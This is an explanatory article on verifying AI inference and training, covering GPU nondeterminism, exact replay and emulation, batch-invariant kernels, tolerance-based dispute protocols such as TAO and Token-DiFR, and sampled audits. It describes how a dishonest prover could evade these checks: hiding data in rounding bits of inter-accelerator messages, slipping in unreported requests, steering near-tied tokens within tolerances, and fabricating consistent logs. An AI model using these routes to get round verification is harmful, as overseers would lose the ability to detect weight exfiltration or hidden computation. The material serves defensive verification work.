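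Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time. But multiplying one row by a matrix gave a different result from multiplying the same row as part of a batch of 2,048. According to the lab, the forward pass of a typical language model contains no atomic additions, and users get varying answers because the batch size changes with the server's load. In another test, Qwen3-235B answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely next token, and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

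Forward passes are not always deterministic. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports two runs in the same process on an NVIDIA GH200 that matched bit for bit at only 30% of positions. PyTorch's deterministic mode did not help. The cause was an attention kernel in NVIDIA's cuDNN library. With that kernel disabled, every position matched, even across machines. An auditor therefore has to test each combination of hardware and software before treating a mismatch as evidence.

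### Identical bits under fixed conditions

If the order of addition depends only on known circumstances, the prover can record them and the verifier can recreate them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) tests whether this works with ordinary, fast kernels. The paper assumes a prover that cheats whenever detection is unlikely. Such a prover might hide messages in the rounding errors of its outputs, where even a network tap would not reveal them, or add unreported requests to a batch.

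The node in these experiments is a language model on one or more accelerators, and its rule covers a whole forward pass. Cankaya used rented NVIDIA GPUs and two common programs for running language models, vLLM and HuggingFace Transformers, without modifying them or turning on any determinism settings. Most prompts were about 10,000 tokens long. Cankaya compared the log-probabilities of possible next tokens and, in Transformers, some intermediate tensors. When comparing generated text under different conditions, Cankaya made every run continue with the same tokens, because otherwise one early difference would have changed the later inputs.

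Repeated runs gave identical bits as long as the GPU model, software versions, weight format, kernels, degree of tensor parallelism and batch size stayed the same. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B processed a 1,134-token prompt ten times on each of seven GPU products, and all ten runs on each product gave identical results. Results also matched between two versions of the A100, and between two versions of the H100 and the H200, but differed between these groups. Three mixture-of-experts models, running under tensor parallelism with about 120,000 tokens of context, also gave repeatable log-probabilities.

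The models came from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families, with weights in formats from 16 bits down to 4. Storing weights in fewer bits is called *quantisation*, and a kernel has to convert them back during the computation. Qwen3 8B, quantised with the GPTQ method, gave repeatable results with the Marlin kernel. When Cankaya switched Marlin off, vLLM used the exllama kernel instead, which contains atomic additions, and repeated runs diverged. The same kind of conversion from 4-bit weights made Kimi-K2-Thinking, another mixture-of-experts model, non-deterministic.

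Running a model on one, two or four A100s with pipeline parallelism gave identical bits, because passing activations between GPUs involves no addition. Updating NVIDIA's CUDA software from version 12.8 to 12.9 also made no difference on the A100, but going from 11.8 to 12.1 changed intermediate tensors by 1% to 5%. Changing the batch size usually changed the results. During *prefill*, when the model reads the prompt, the differences between batch sizes disappeared above about 4,000 tokens. During *decode*, when it generates one token at a time, neighbouring batch sizes such as 4 and 5 occasionally gave identical bits.

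### What the prover has to record

From these results Cankaya derives a list of what a verifier needs to know, besides the inputs and the sampling settings:

1. the GPU model;
2. the exact weights, in the format in use;
3. the way the operator splits the model between accelerators, for prefill and decode separately;
4. the software versions and any custom kernels;
5. the batch size at every forward pass.

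Only the batch size changes while the server runs, so the prover would log one extra whole number per forward pass. But if a server mixes prefill and decode in one forward pass, the log must also include each request's status and length, according to a footnote in Cankaya's paper.

Servers may also read a long prompt in several chunks, and they keep the intermediate values of earlier tokens in a *KV cache* so that later requests with the same beginning can reuse them. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of these choices on Llama 3.1 8B, run with vLLM in its default mode, by comparing logits, the raw scores from which a model derives its probabilities. Different chunk sizes gave identical logits in 49 of 90 comparisons, and reusing cached values instead of recomputing them gave identical logits in 3 of 14. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible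 RL Training* (2025) also names the cache as a cause of varying answers in SGLang, another program for serving language models. For an exact replay, the log would therefore have to contain the cached values or enough history to recompute them as the server did, which may include earlier requests from other users.

Cankaya saw the number of neighbouring requests affect a result, but never their words. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) tested programs that turn texts into vectors for searching, and found that the words can matter too. One 8-bit format sets its scale from the contents of the whole batch, so results changed by up to 0.03 depending on the other texts. A verifier would need the whole batch to replay such a model. Cankaya allows this as an alternative to recording the batch size.

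### Emulating a GPU on an ordinary processor

A verifier may not own the GPUs that the prover used, so Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces every rounding step of the GPU. *Tensor cores*, units that multiply small matrices, do most of the arithmetic. On an A100, a tensor core adds eight products and a running total in one operation. It shifts the numbers to line up with the largest one, cuts off whatever falls outside a 26-bit window and adds the rest as integers. The emulator does the same, with a separate profile for each generation of chip.

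Exponentials, reciprocals and square roots needed another approach, because GPUs compute them with special circuits whose results can be off by up to two units in the last binary place. Cankaya ran the exponential circuit on every possible 32-bit input and stored the results in a 4 GB table. The emulator must also combine blocks of a matrix in the same order as each kernel, and round to 16 bits wherever the GPU writes a tensor to memory. The order of the blocks is known for CUTLASS, an open library of kernels, but PyTorch normally uses cuBLAS, a proprietary library that selects a kernel based on the size of the matrices. Cankaya found no obvious pattern in these selections and catalogued them.

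In tests on Qwen3 4B, the emulator matched CUTLASS on every value in the model's feed-forward blocks on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. On the A100, it also matched all 71 million values in an attention block for a text of 4,000 tokens, and a full pass through the model's 36 layers for texts of 32 and 250 tokens.

The results with cuBLAS were more mixed. With the catalogue, the emulator matched on the A100 and L40S at four lengths between 100 and 4,000 tokens. On the H100 it failed at 100 tokens because cuBLAS used a kernel whose inner workings NVIDIA keeps secret, and 37.9% of the values in one matrix product differed. On the L40, the emulator's CUTLASS version disagreed with cuBLAS on 42.1% of a block's outputs at 256 tokens and 16.7% at 8,000. Most differences were one or two units in the last place, but a hash comparison would still have failed.

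To keep the cost down, the prover would hash a single tensor from late in each computation, and the verifier would recompute a random sample. If a fraction p of the records is false, a sample of k records contains at least one false record with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Cankaya assumes 50 batches of 64 requests each, so k = 3,200. If 0.1% of the records are false, P is about 96%. Based on a count of arithmetic operations, about three server processors could check this many requests every day, but Cankaya suggests allowing at least ten times as many processors for the emulation. However, the 96% figure treats all 3,200 requests as independent. If the prover adds an unreported request to 0.1% of its batches, a sample of 50 has a 5% chance of including one of those batches.

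### Rounding errors as a fingerprint

Exact replay would also give the verifier evidence about the prover's equipment. If a prover claims to have used an A100 but used an H100, the rounding errors will generally not match a replay for the A100. Cankaya therefore describes rounding as a fingerprint of the hardware and software.

The fingerprint is much fainter if the verifier replays on a different kind of GPU without emulating the original one. Cankaya measured this by running a model on two different GPUs, with a different configuration on each. The table gives the size of the resulting difference divided by the size of the difference from changing the GPU alone. A ratio near 1 means the verifier cannot detect the change of configuration.

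| What differed from the claim | Ratio in prefill | Ratio in decode |
|---|---|---|
| Method of computing attention | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Quantisation method (AWQ or GPTQ) | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Marlin kernel on or off | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Batch size | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Degree of tensor parallelism | 0.90 | not given |

Exact replay is more sensitive, but it still cannot distinguish an H200 from an H100, or CUDA 12.9 from 12.8 on an A100, because each pair gives the same bits. A more serious problem for Cankaya's purpose is that prompts above about 4,000 tokens gave the same bits at every batch size during prefill, so an unreported request in such a batch would not change the other requests' results. The emulator can also produce an A100's bits on an ordinary processor. Matching bits are therefore evidence of how the arithmetic was done, and only indirectly of which machine did it.

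Cankaya's paper is a single-author preprint. *Signed but Steerable* supports parts of it, since it also found that repeated PyTorch runs were identical but that results changed with batch size and between processors. These measurements don't test the emulator, whose results are Cankaya's own. The code is public, and other researchers should repeat the tests before anyone relies on the emulator to enforce an agreement.

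### Kernels that ignore the batch

An operator can also make the results independent of the batch size, so that nobody has to record it. Thinking Machines Lab did this by using one configuration of the matrix-multiplication kernel for all batch sizes. Attention needed more care, because its sums grow with the length of the text and a kernel often has to split them into parts. The number of parts normally depends on how many are needed to keep the cores busy, so a kernel might split 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250. Thinking Machines Lab fixed the size of the parts instead, so 1,000 tokens always become three parts of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

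Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% for this method, but Thinking Machines Lab gives that figure only for the matrix-multiplication kernel compared with cuBLAS. When it tested a whole server, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with vLLM's default kernels and 42 seconds with the batch-invariant ones, or 62% longer. An earlier version took 55 seconds.

Later papers claim much smaller losses. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a second attention kernel that spreads one text over several cores but adds in the same order as the first. The report calls the overhead of its batch-invariant kernels minimal but gives no measurement with that claim. *EigenAI* (2026) reports 95% to 98% of cuBLAS's speed for matrix kernels that always add in the same order. *Detent* (2026) prevents the choice of kernel from depending on the batch and claims nearly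 the speed of an unmodified server. The speeds of EigenAI and Detent are their developers' own figures. A system called LLM-42, as *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes it, generates text with fast kernels, checks it with a fixed order of addition and goes back if the two disagree, so only the requests that need determinism require extra computation.

Batch invariance alone does not guarantee identical results. Qin and colleagues tested vLLM's batch-invariant mode and SGLang's deterministic mode, each with two attention kernels. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four combinations passed every comparison. The fourth matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between decode and a fresh prefill of the same text. On Gemma 3 4B, all four combinations had mismatches in every category, including batch size.

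Their own server, Vosti, chooses its kernels for the model and the deployment and doesn't change them with the load. One machine-checked proof shows that every reusable value in the cache equals what a fresh computation would give. Another shows that the kernels perform the same operations in the same order for a request, whatever else is in the batch. Vosti matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than the default modes. The proofs rely on the compiler that turns the kernels into machine code, and they don't show that the outputs are right, since a server can repeat the same error every time.

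Batch-invariant kernels also remove evidence that a verifier might want, because the outputs no longer depend on the batch size. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require provers to use kernels without this invariance.

### Getting the same bits from different chips

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) fixes the order of addition on every chip. A client gives the same training job to two or more providers, only one of which needs to be honest. If their results differ, a referee with little computing power finds out who is wrong. The node is a single tensor operation. The procedure for two providers is as follows.

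1. Each provider sends hashes of the states it saved during training. The referee finds the first interval in which the hashes part, and the providers rerun that interval with more frequent saves until one step remains.
2. For that step, each provider hashes the inputs and outputs of every operation, and the referee finds the first operation on which the two records differ.
3. If the providers disagree about the operation or its inputs, the referee checks the agreed model and the earlier hashes. If they disagree only about the output, the referee recomputes that one operation.

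With 20 saves at each level, each provider reruns less than 6% of the training (1/20 + 1/400 + …). But if every provider is dishonest, the referee accepts a wrong result.

Two honest providers with different GPUs must get identical results, so Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps. When it multiplies matrices, different cores can compute different entries in any order, but the terms of each entry's sum are always added from first to last. With RepOps, training a Llama model with a billion weights took 67% longer on an A100 and 374% longer on the smaller T4. RepOps works only with 32-bit numbers and a single GPU per provider.

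*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) lets each chip add in its own order and removes the resulting differences by rounding. The trainer computes with 64-bit numbers and rounds the output of every layer to 32 bits. This usually erases the difference between two chips' results, unless the results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, when rounding to four digits, the trainer might get 2000.4999 and round down to 2000, while the auditor gets 2000.5001 and rounds up to 2001. The trainer therefore logs that it rounded down, and the auditor does the same.

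Copying all of the trainer's rounding decisions would cause the auditor to make new errors. If the trainer gets 2000.0001 and logs "down", an auditor who gets 1999.9999 and rounds down ends up with 1999 instead of 2000. The trainer therefore logs a direction only when its value is far enough from the rounded value, and otherwise tells the auditor to round normally.

With this method, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical weights in every pairing of trainer and auditor. The experiments covered the full training of ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and the fine-tuning of a GPT-2 model with 117 million. The method made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The compressed log was about 96 MB per training step for ResNet-50 and 20 MB for GPT-2, although the auditor needed only 20 to 25 of the logged decisions at each step.

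The log also gives a dishonest trainer some freedom. If n values lie near a rounding boundary, the trainer can choose among up to 2ⁿ slightly different models, and the auditor will follow any of those choices. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this is too little freedom to plant an arbitrary backdoor, because the trainer must still use the agreed data and settings, but they leave a full analysis to later work. Arun and colleagues object that the discrepancies between chips are not guaranteed to stay small enough for rounding to remove, and that the trainer has to store and send many rounding decisions.

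### Training runs and very large deployments

Cankaya's results cover only inference. Training adds the backward pass, where atomic additions are more common. Cankaya notes that FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention kernel, has them in parts of its backward pass, though it also offers a deterministic setting. DeepSeek describes replacing such additions in its training software by having each group of cores add into a separate area of memory, then combining the areas in a fixed order.

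Exact replay of training has worked on a small scale, as in the fine-tuning audits of Xia and colleagues, where both sides used the same type of accelerator. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports a reinforcement-learning run of a 1.7-billion-weight model in which the program that generated answers and the program that trained on them computed identical probabilities. The run shows that two programs can get identical results from a forward pass, but it did not test whether an outsider could reproduce the weight updates.

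Large training runs also sum gradients over thousands of accelerators, and both Verde and the rounding method leave distributed training to future work. TBIK is a step towards it because, according to *Detent*, it uses the same order of addition at every degree of tensor parallelism. A verifier could then use fewer accelerators than the prover. DeepSeek's report is the best evidence that deterministic training is practical at the largest scale, but it is a developer's account of its own software rather than a replay by someone who distrusts the developer.

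For inference, Cankaya reran chosen prompts on rented machines and did not replay the records of a live service, whose load, cache and software keep changing. An operator with several kinds of chip and its own kernels would have to give the verifier the details of each. The emulator covers only NVIDIA chips and models without mixture-of-experts layers. Cankaya inspected the code of one mixture-of-experts model and found no kind of arithmetic that the emulator lacks, but has not yet extended the emulator to such models.

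## Whether agreement within an error bound is enough

If an operator did not record the details needed for exact replay, or will not share them, a verifier can only rerun the computation on similar hardware and accept the logged result if the two are close enough. How much this proves depends on how much honest results normally differ and on what a dishonest operator could do within that margin.

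### Why small differences usually don't matter

Rounding rarely changes what a user sees. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) ran language models on different GPUs with the same random seed and the same preceding text, and more than 98% of the chosen tokens matched. In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) compared the output of every operation in three networks across several GPUs. The differences were typically between a millionth and a hundred-thousandth and did not grow systematically from the first operation to the last. Software developers also work with tolerances. *MemVanta* (2026), which concerns running compressed models on ordinary processors, recommends comparing activations and logits with those of a trusted program and allowing documented deviations, because large differences are the ones that point to bugs.

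A customer comparing several providers also cannot expect them all to use the same chips, and one provider may serve a model on several kinds. Forcing every chip to add numbers in the same order would mean giving up the chipmakers' fast libraries. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) call exact reproduction infeasible. Cankaya's reruns matched exactly, so that claim is too strong, but they matched only because Cankaya knew and fixed all the conditions.

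Finally, the deviations that customers worry about tend to be much larger than rounding errors, so a verifier can usually catch them without requiring values to match to the last bit. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests of companies serving the Kimi K2 model, in which some services' use of external tools was only 61% to 72% similar to a reference. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study of 31 commercial services for Llama models, 11 of which gave answers statistically incompatible with the published weights.

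### A bound for one operation

Yao and colleagues built TAO (called NAO in an earlier version of their paper) to check a network within justifiable tolerances. Each node is a single tensor operation and has two tolerances.

The first comes from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. A machine that follows the usual standard, IEEE 754, rounds the exact result of each addition or multiplication to the nearest number it can store. The stored result equals the exact one times (1 + δ), where the size of δ is at most the *unit roundoff*, u. For 32-bit numbers, u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

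Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of K products. In the worst order of addition, one of these products goes through K roundings: one when the machine computes it and K − 1 as the machine adds the others. Together, K roundings can change a number by at most the fraction

γ_K = Ku / (1 − Ku)

The error in the sum is therefore at most γ_K times the sum of the products' magnitudes. For K = 4,096, Ku is 2¹² × 2⁻²⁴ = 2⁻¹², or about 0.000244. Dividing by 1 − 0.000244 hardly changes this, so the error is at most about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ times the summed magnitudes.

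The bound holds for any order in which a chip adds the products, but it is loose. If the products' magnitudes add up to 1,000 but positive and negative products cancel to leave a result of 2, the bound allows an error of 0.24, which is 12% of the result. The formula also requires Ku to be less than 1. If a chip kept the running total of 4,096 products in a 16-bit format, Ku would be at least 2 and the formula would give no bound.

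In practice, rounding errors go in both directions and partly cancel. If they are independent and average zero, the likely error grows with √K rather than K. Yao and colleagues therefore prefer a probabilistic bound of about 4u√K, which holds with probability at least 99.93%. For K = 4,096, the bound is 4 × 64 × 2⁻²⁴, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, and is sixteen times tighter.

The second tolerance comes from measurement. Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 sample inputs and four types of NVIDIA GPU (the RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100). For each operation, they compared the outputs of every pair of GPUs and recorded percentiles of the differences, such as the median and the 99th percentile. They took the largest value of each percentile over all pairs and inputs and multiplied it by three as a safety margin. For language models, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical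 bounds. This tolerance is much tighter, but it depends on the sample. A new chip or library version can exceed it even when the computation is correct, and someone then has to recalibrate.

When two parties in TAO disagree about a final output, they search for a single operation to test. TAO does not add up the error bounds across operations, because the total for a deep network would be too loose to be useful.

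### Narrowing a dispute

TAO's search relies on commitments to the model and its intermediate results. A *Merkle tree* hashes the parts of a record, then hashes those hashes together in groups until a single root remains. The root serves as a commitment to every part, and a short list of hashes is enough to prove that a particular part belongs to the record.

1. The model's owner traces the program into a graph of operations, between 1,000 and 5,000 for the models that Yao and colleagues tested. The owner publishes the roots of three trees, which cover the weights, the graph and the measured thresholds.
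2. A provider runs the model and publishes a hash that covers the model, the input, the output and details such as the type of chip. The provider also puts up a deposit. If nobody objects within a fixed period, the result stands.
3. A challenger who reruns the model and gets a result outside the thresholds can open a dispute. The provider then divides the graph into consecutive slices and commits to the inputs and outputs of each.
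4. The challenger recomputes the slices and names the first one whose output is outside its thresholds. This also means accepting the outputs of all the earlier slices. The provider divides the named slice again, and the two repeat this step until one operation remains.
5. Both sides now agree on the inputs to that operation. If the provider's output is outside the theoretical bound, the provider loses. Otherwise, several independent parties rerun the operation and vote according to the measured thresholds.

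With two slices per round, each round roughly halves the graph, so ten rounds reduce a graph of 1,000 operations to a single operation. The four models in the tests needed 11 to 13 rounds because their graphs were larger. With twelve slices per round, BERT-large needed about three. Over the whole dispute, a challenger's computation was equivalent to 0.39 to 1.24 forward passes.

TAO narrows disputes in a similar way to Verde, but does not need slower kernels that give identical bits on every chip. But the parties must exchange actual tensors during a dispute, because hashes cannot show whether two values are close, and the final vote depends on an honest majority. The challenger also needs the weights, so TAO suits open models better than secret ones.

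### How TAO performed

The tests used 32-bit arithmetic and covered the image classifier ResNet-152, the language models BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, and the image generator Stable Diffusion v1-5. On Qwen3-8B, TAO's settings for predictable software behaviour added 0.3% to the running time. This figure comes from comparing runs with and without those settings, so it excludes the time needed to store every intermediate tensor. The measured thresholds caused no false disputes in 1,000 honest runs, although a true rate of up to about 0.3% would be consistent with that result.

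Yao and colleagues also attacked their own system. The simulated attacker knew all the thresholds and used gradients to adjust intermediate values, trying to change the model's answer without crossing any threshold. No attack succeeded against the measured thresholds, even when Yao and colleagues tripled them. With only the probabilistic bound, up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded, depending on the target. With the worst-case bound, up to 12.6% succeeded on Qwen3-8B and up to 58.6% on BERT-large.

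These tests mostly left out the easiest targets for an attacker. Yao and colleagues ranked the possible answers by how far they were behind the model's first choice, divided them into five groups and picked targets at random from each. Even in the nearest group, their figures for Qwen3-8B imply an average gap of about 18 between the logits of the target and the first choice, and the failed attacks narrowed it by about 0.8. A shift of 0.8 would be enough to change the answer when two tokens are almost tied, as "Queens" and "New York" apparently were in Thinking Machines Lab's experiment. Yao and colleagues recognise that near ties need special treatment, and suggest that the parties agree beforehand on a rule for choosing among tokens whose logits are within the tolerance.

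The deposit is meant to compensate for imperfect detection. Let ε₁ be the *miss rate*, the share of checked cheating that a check fails to detect, and ε₂ the rate at which honest providers are penalised by mistake. If someone checks a fraction φ of all results, a cheat is caught with probability d = φ(1 − ε₁). Cheating to save money does not pay if the penalty S satisfies

S > (C − C′) / (d − ε₂)

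where C is the cost of running the agreed model and C′ the cost of running a cheaper one. Suppose these costs are 10 cents and 4 cents, somebody checks 5% of results, the miss rate is 10% and the false-penalty rate is 0.1%. Then d is 4.5%, and the penalty must exceed 6/0.044, or about 136 cents. But this calculation only applies to a provider that cheats to save money. A prover that wants to hide a computation may be happy to pay.

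### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

The check that Karvonen and colleagues propose needs no intermediate tensors. The node is the whole model, and its messages are the tokens of an answer. Their main method, Token-DiFR, depends on how a server chooses each token. Many servers add random noise to the logits and pick the token with the highest total:

z_i = ℓ_i + T·g_i

Here ℓ_i is the logit of token i, g_i is its noise, and T is the *temperature*, which controls how random the choice is. If the provider uses an agreed random seed, the verifier can generate the same noise. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, which is faster than generating the answer again. At each position, the verifier finds the token with the highest total and subtracts the total of the provider's token from it. This difference, capped at a maximum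 value, is the score for the provider's token.

Suppose three tokens have logits 5.0, 4.0 and 1.0, and noise 0.2, 1.3 and 0.5, with T = 1. The totals are 5.2, 5.3 and 1.5, so the second token should win. The score is 0 if the provider sent the second token, 0.1 if it sent the first, and 3.8 if it sent the third. Rounding might explain a score of 0.1, but almost certainly not 3.8. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold based on honest runs.

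Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with about a million tokens per configuration. The honest runs used different GPUs and degrees of tensor parallelism. The dishonest runs used weights quantised to 4 bits, a KV cache quantised to 8 bits, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or the wrong seed. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three. A score of 1 means the test separates honest from dishonest batches perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. The scores count only thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest batches, a share called the *false-alarm rate*.

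| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit KV cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

The test never detected the change in temperature on this model, because differences between GPUs running the model as specified hid it. When the provider and the verifier used the same setup, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. A simpler statistic, which measures how improbable the chosen tokens were on average, did detect the change without matching hardware. But a provider can evade that check by quantising the model and then adjusting the temperature until the average matches the expected value. Karvonen and colleagues tried this, and Token-DiFR still detected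 the quantisation.

The verifier also has to decide which runs count as honest. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, HuggingFace produced differences about as large as those from quantising the KV cache. Karvonen and colleagues therefore excluded HuggingFace from their honest baseline, though someone who uses it to run the model might object.

A second method, Activation-DiFR, needs far fewer tokens. The provider compresses a token's activations from thousands of numbers to a few by multiplying them by a random matrix that both parties know, then sends the result. The verifier compresses its own activations in the same way and measures the distance between the two results. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, this detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from two tokens and a quantised KV cache from 16. But the method cannot detect whether the model chose the tokens. A provider could write any text it liked, run the correct model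 on it and send valid activations.

Karvonen and colleagues also tried Token-DiFR on five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. They set the temperature to zero, so the model always chose the most likely token and they didn't need a seed. Groq's results were close to the 16-bit reference and SiliconFlow's to an 8-bit version, as each had advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score therefore shows that a provider followed a different specification, but not that it cheated. A low score can also mislead, since a provider could run the proper model only when a customer asks for temperature zero.

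### Auditing a sample of requests

The system Guo and colleagues propose also works for secret models. The provider commits to a full-precision version of the model and to the logits behind every answer. An auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's and later requires the provider to prove how far its logits were from those the full-precision model would have given for the same tokens. The proof uses cryptography or secure hardware and does not reveal the weights. Replacing the model shifts these distances, and using fewer bits spreads them out.

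Proofs are expensive, but the auditor needs only a few. If a provider cheats on a fraction α of requests, and the test recognises a dishonest answer with probability q and never flags an honest one, the number of audits needed to keep the provider's chance of escaping down to η is

N = ln η / ln(1 − αq)

Guo and colleagues take α = 10%, q = 1% and η = 5%, which gives about 3,000 audits. They report an overhead of around 1% for their prototype. The calculation assumes the provider cheats on at least a tenth of requests, as it might to save money. If it cheats on one in a thousand, the same formula gives about 300,000.

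*One Token Is Enough* describes a test that requires less from the provider, with no log, seed or proof. The auditor repeatedly sends a prompt such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100" and compares the distribution of the answers with the expected one. This can only show which model usually answers, not whether any particular answer came from it. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a similar limit for methods that prove only some layers of a model, where a sealed record can contain invalid computation in any part the auditor doesn't check.

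### What fits inside the tolerance

Every tolerance lets some wrong results pass. In the three-node network, suppose the check allows A and B to be off by up to 0.001 each. On the inputs (1, 2), a dishonest operator can make A send 3.001 and B send 0.001. C then correctly computes 3.001 + 5 × 0.001 = 3.006. Every node passes, but the output is off by six times the tolerance. Ordinary rounding errors would seldom line up like this, but a dishonest operator can choose errors that do.

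*Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (Chen, 2026) measured how much a tolerance can miss. The study concerns two interchangeable kernels for models that multiply 8-bit whole numbers. Adding whole numbers is exact in any order, so the kernels can differ only in the last stage, where they multiply each sum by two scaling factors and round it to a 16-bit number. Chen introduced faults into a copy of this calculation, using data from 196 layers of Qwen3-1.7B, and applied seven checks. One check accepted any output within one step of the correct 16-bit number, which is the smallest tolerance that lets fault-free kernels pass.

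The checks missed four of the five rounding faults every time. For example, one rounded the scaling factors before using them, and another rounded the result twice. Each fault moved an output to the neighbouring 16-bit number at most, a difference the tolerance had to allow. The checks always detected when the two kernels received different inputs, which often moved outputs by hundreds or thousands of steps. Chen had proposed the checks as a way to decide whether kernels are interchangeable, but withdrew that claim.

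Chen removes the need for a tolerance by making every scaling factor a power of two. Multiplying by such a factor only shifts the binary point, just as multiplying by ten shifts the decimal point. The order of the two multiplications then no longer matters, and a verifier can require identical results. After Chen requantised the model, the kernels agreed on all 196 layers, compared with 8 before. The generated text was identical on all eight test prompts for models with 1.7, 8 and 14 billion weights, whereas none had matched before. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, changed by +0.32%, −0.28% and +0.48%. The experiments used one pair of kernels and one type of GPU, so the effects elsewhere are unknown, but the four undetected faults are enough to show that a check using the tolerance can miss faults.

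An error bound can miss more alterations when honest setups vary more. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) found this for quantised weights. A verifier who doesn't know which software produced a file must allow for every possibility, and the more possibilities there are, the more altered weights the file can conceal.

Supporters of statistical tests reply that a tolerance still limits how much a prover can hide, though not to zero. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, calculated that such a test could limit the information hidden in the answers of one 30-billion-weight model to less than 0.5% of the traffic. The reply is convincing for tokens, because a verifier who knows the seed rarely has to accept more than two or three alternatives at any position.

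Agreement within an error bound is less convincing for the messages between accelerators. The 50 MB tensor in Avesani and colleagues' example contains about 25 million numbers. If the tolerance lets a prover choose the last bit of each number, one message can carry about 3 MB of hidden data, and the model sends such a message every few milliseconds. A statistical test on the last bits might detect a crude attempt, but encrypted data looks random, and the rounding errors it replaces might too.

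### Which purposes need exact agreement

A customer who wants the advertised model at the advertised precision does not need exact agreement. A provider's usual shortcuts affect thousands of tokens in the same way, so a statistical test can detect them without requiring the provider to own particular chips.

Most engineers comparing two different programs don't need exact agreement, and TTrace found its bugs using a tolerance. Exact agreement is necessary when a fault is as small as a rounding error, or when somebody wants to certify that two kernels are interchangeable. It is also easy to achieve when an engineer controls identical machines, which is why SCOUT can compare hashes. A researcher who replaces a message and replays the rest can tolerate some variation between runs if the replacement has a clearly larger effect.

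Accusing a particular prover requires stronger evidence. Suppose a test has a false-alarm rate of 1% and catches every dishonest batch, and one batch in 1,000 is dishonest. Among 1,000 batches there will be about ten false alarms and one true alarm, so most of the provers that the test flags will be innocent. An alarm is a good reason to investigate, but it is not proof of misbehavior like the signed evidence that PeerReview produces. To get proof, the verifier needs either an exact replay under recorded conditions or a single operation whose output is outside the worst-case bound.

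Exact agreement matters most to a verifier who is worried about hidden messages or a few unreported requests. A prover can keep such activity rare enough to escape a test that averages over many requests, and small enough to stay within the error allowed for each operation. Cankaya's exact replay is designed for this verifier, although it partly fails on long prompts.

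## Which messages must be recorded, and by whom

Replay can test only the messages that somebody recorded. An engineer can record almost every message from inside the program that runs the network, but a verifier who distrusts the operator can't rely on logs from the operator's program. The verifier can instead attach a network tap to a cable, but the tap copies only what crosses that cable.

### Recording inside the software

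PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, lets a programmer attach a *hook* to any module of a network. A hook is a function that receives the module's input and output tensors each time the module runs. nnsight, a library for interpretability research, gives similar access and also lets a researcher replace a value partway through a run. Other tools log the collective operations between accelerators, such as all-reduces. PyTorch's Flight Recorder, for example, records the type, tensor sizes and status of recent operations. This helps an engineer find the accelerator that is holding up a job, but the log doesn't include the values in the tensors.

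Hooks can record values that never leave a chip, which a network tap can't do. If A, B and C from the three-node network are separate modules on one accelerator, hooks can record the 3 and the 0. But fast kernels often merge several operations without writing the intermediate results to the accelerator's main memory, so hooks can't read them. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, therefore treat each merged block as a single unit and record only its input and output.

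Recording this way need not slow training much if the program stores hashes instead of tensors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose hashing six tensors per layer at every training step. They report that a simple version adds 1.6% to 3.3% to the training time, and they expect an optimised one to add 0.5% to 1.5%.

The harder problem is that the operator produces every record. As Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out, a trainer could invent a consistent set of records for a computation that never happened, and a hash chain would protect those records from later changes as securely as it protects true ones. An independent record therefore has to come from a source outside the operator's control. Hooks are enough for engineers and interpretability researchers, who trust their own machines.

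### How much there is to record

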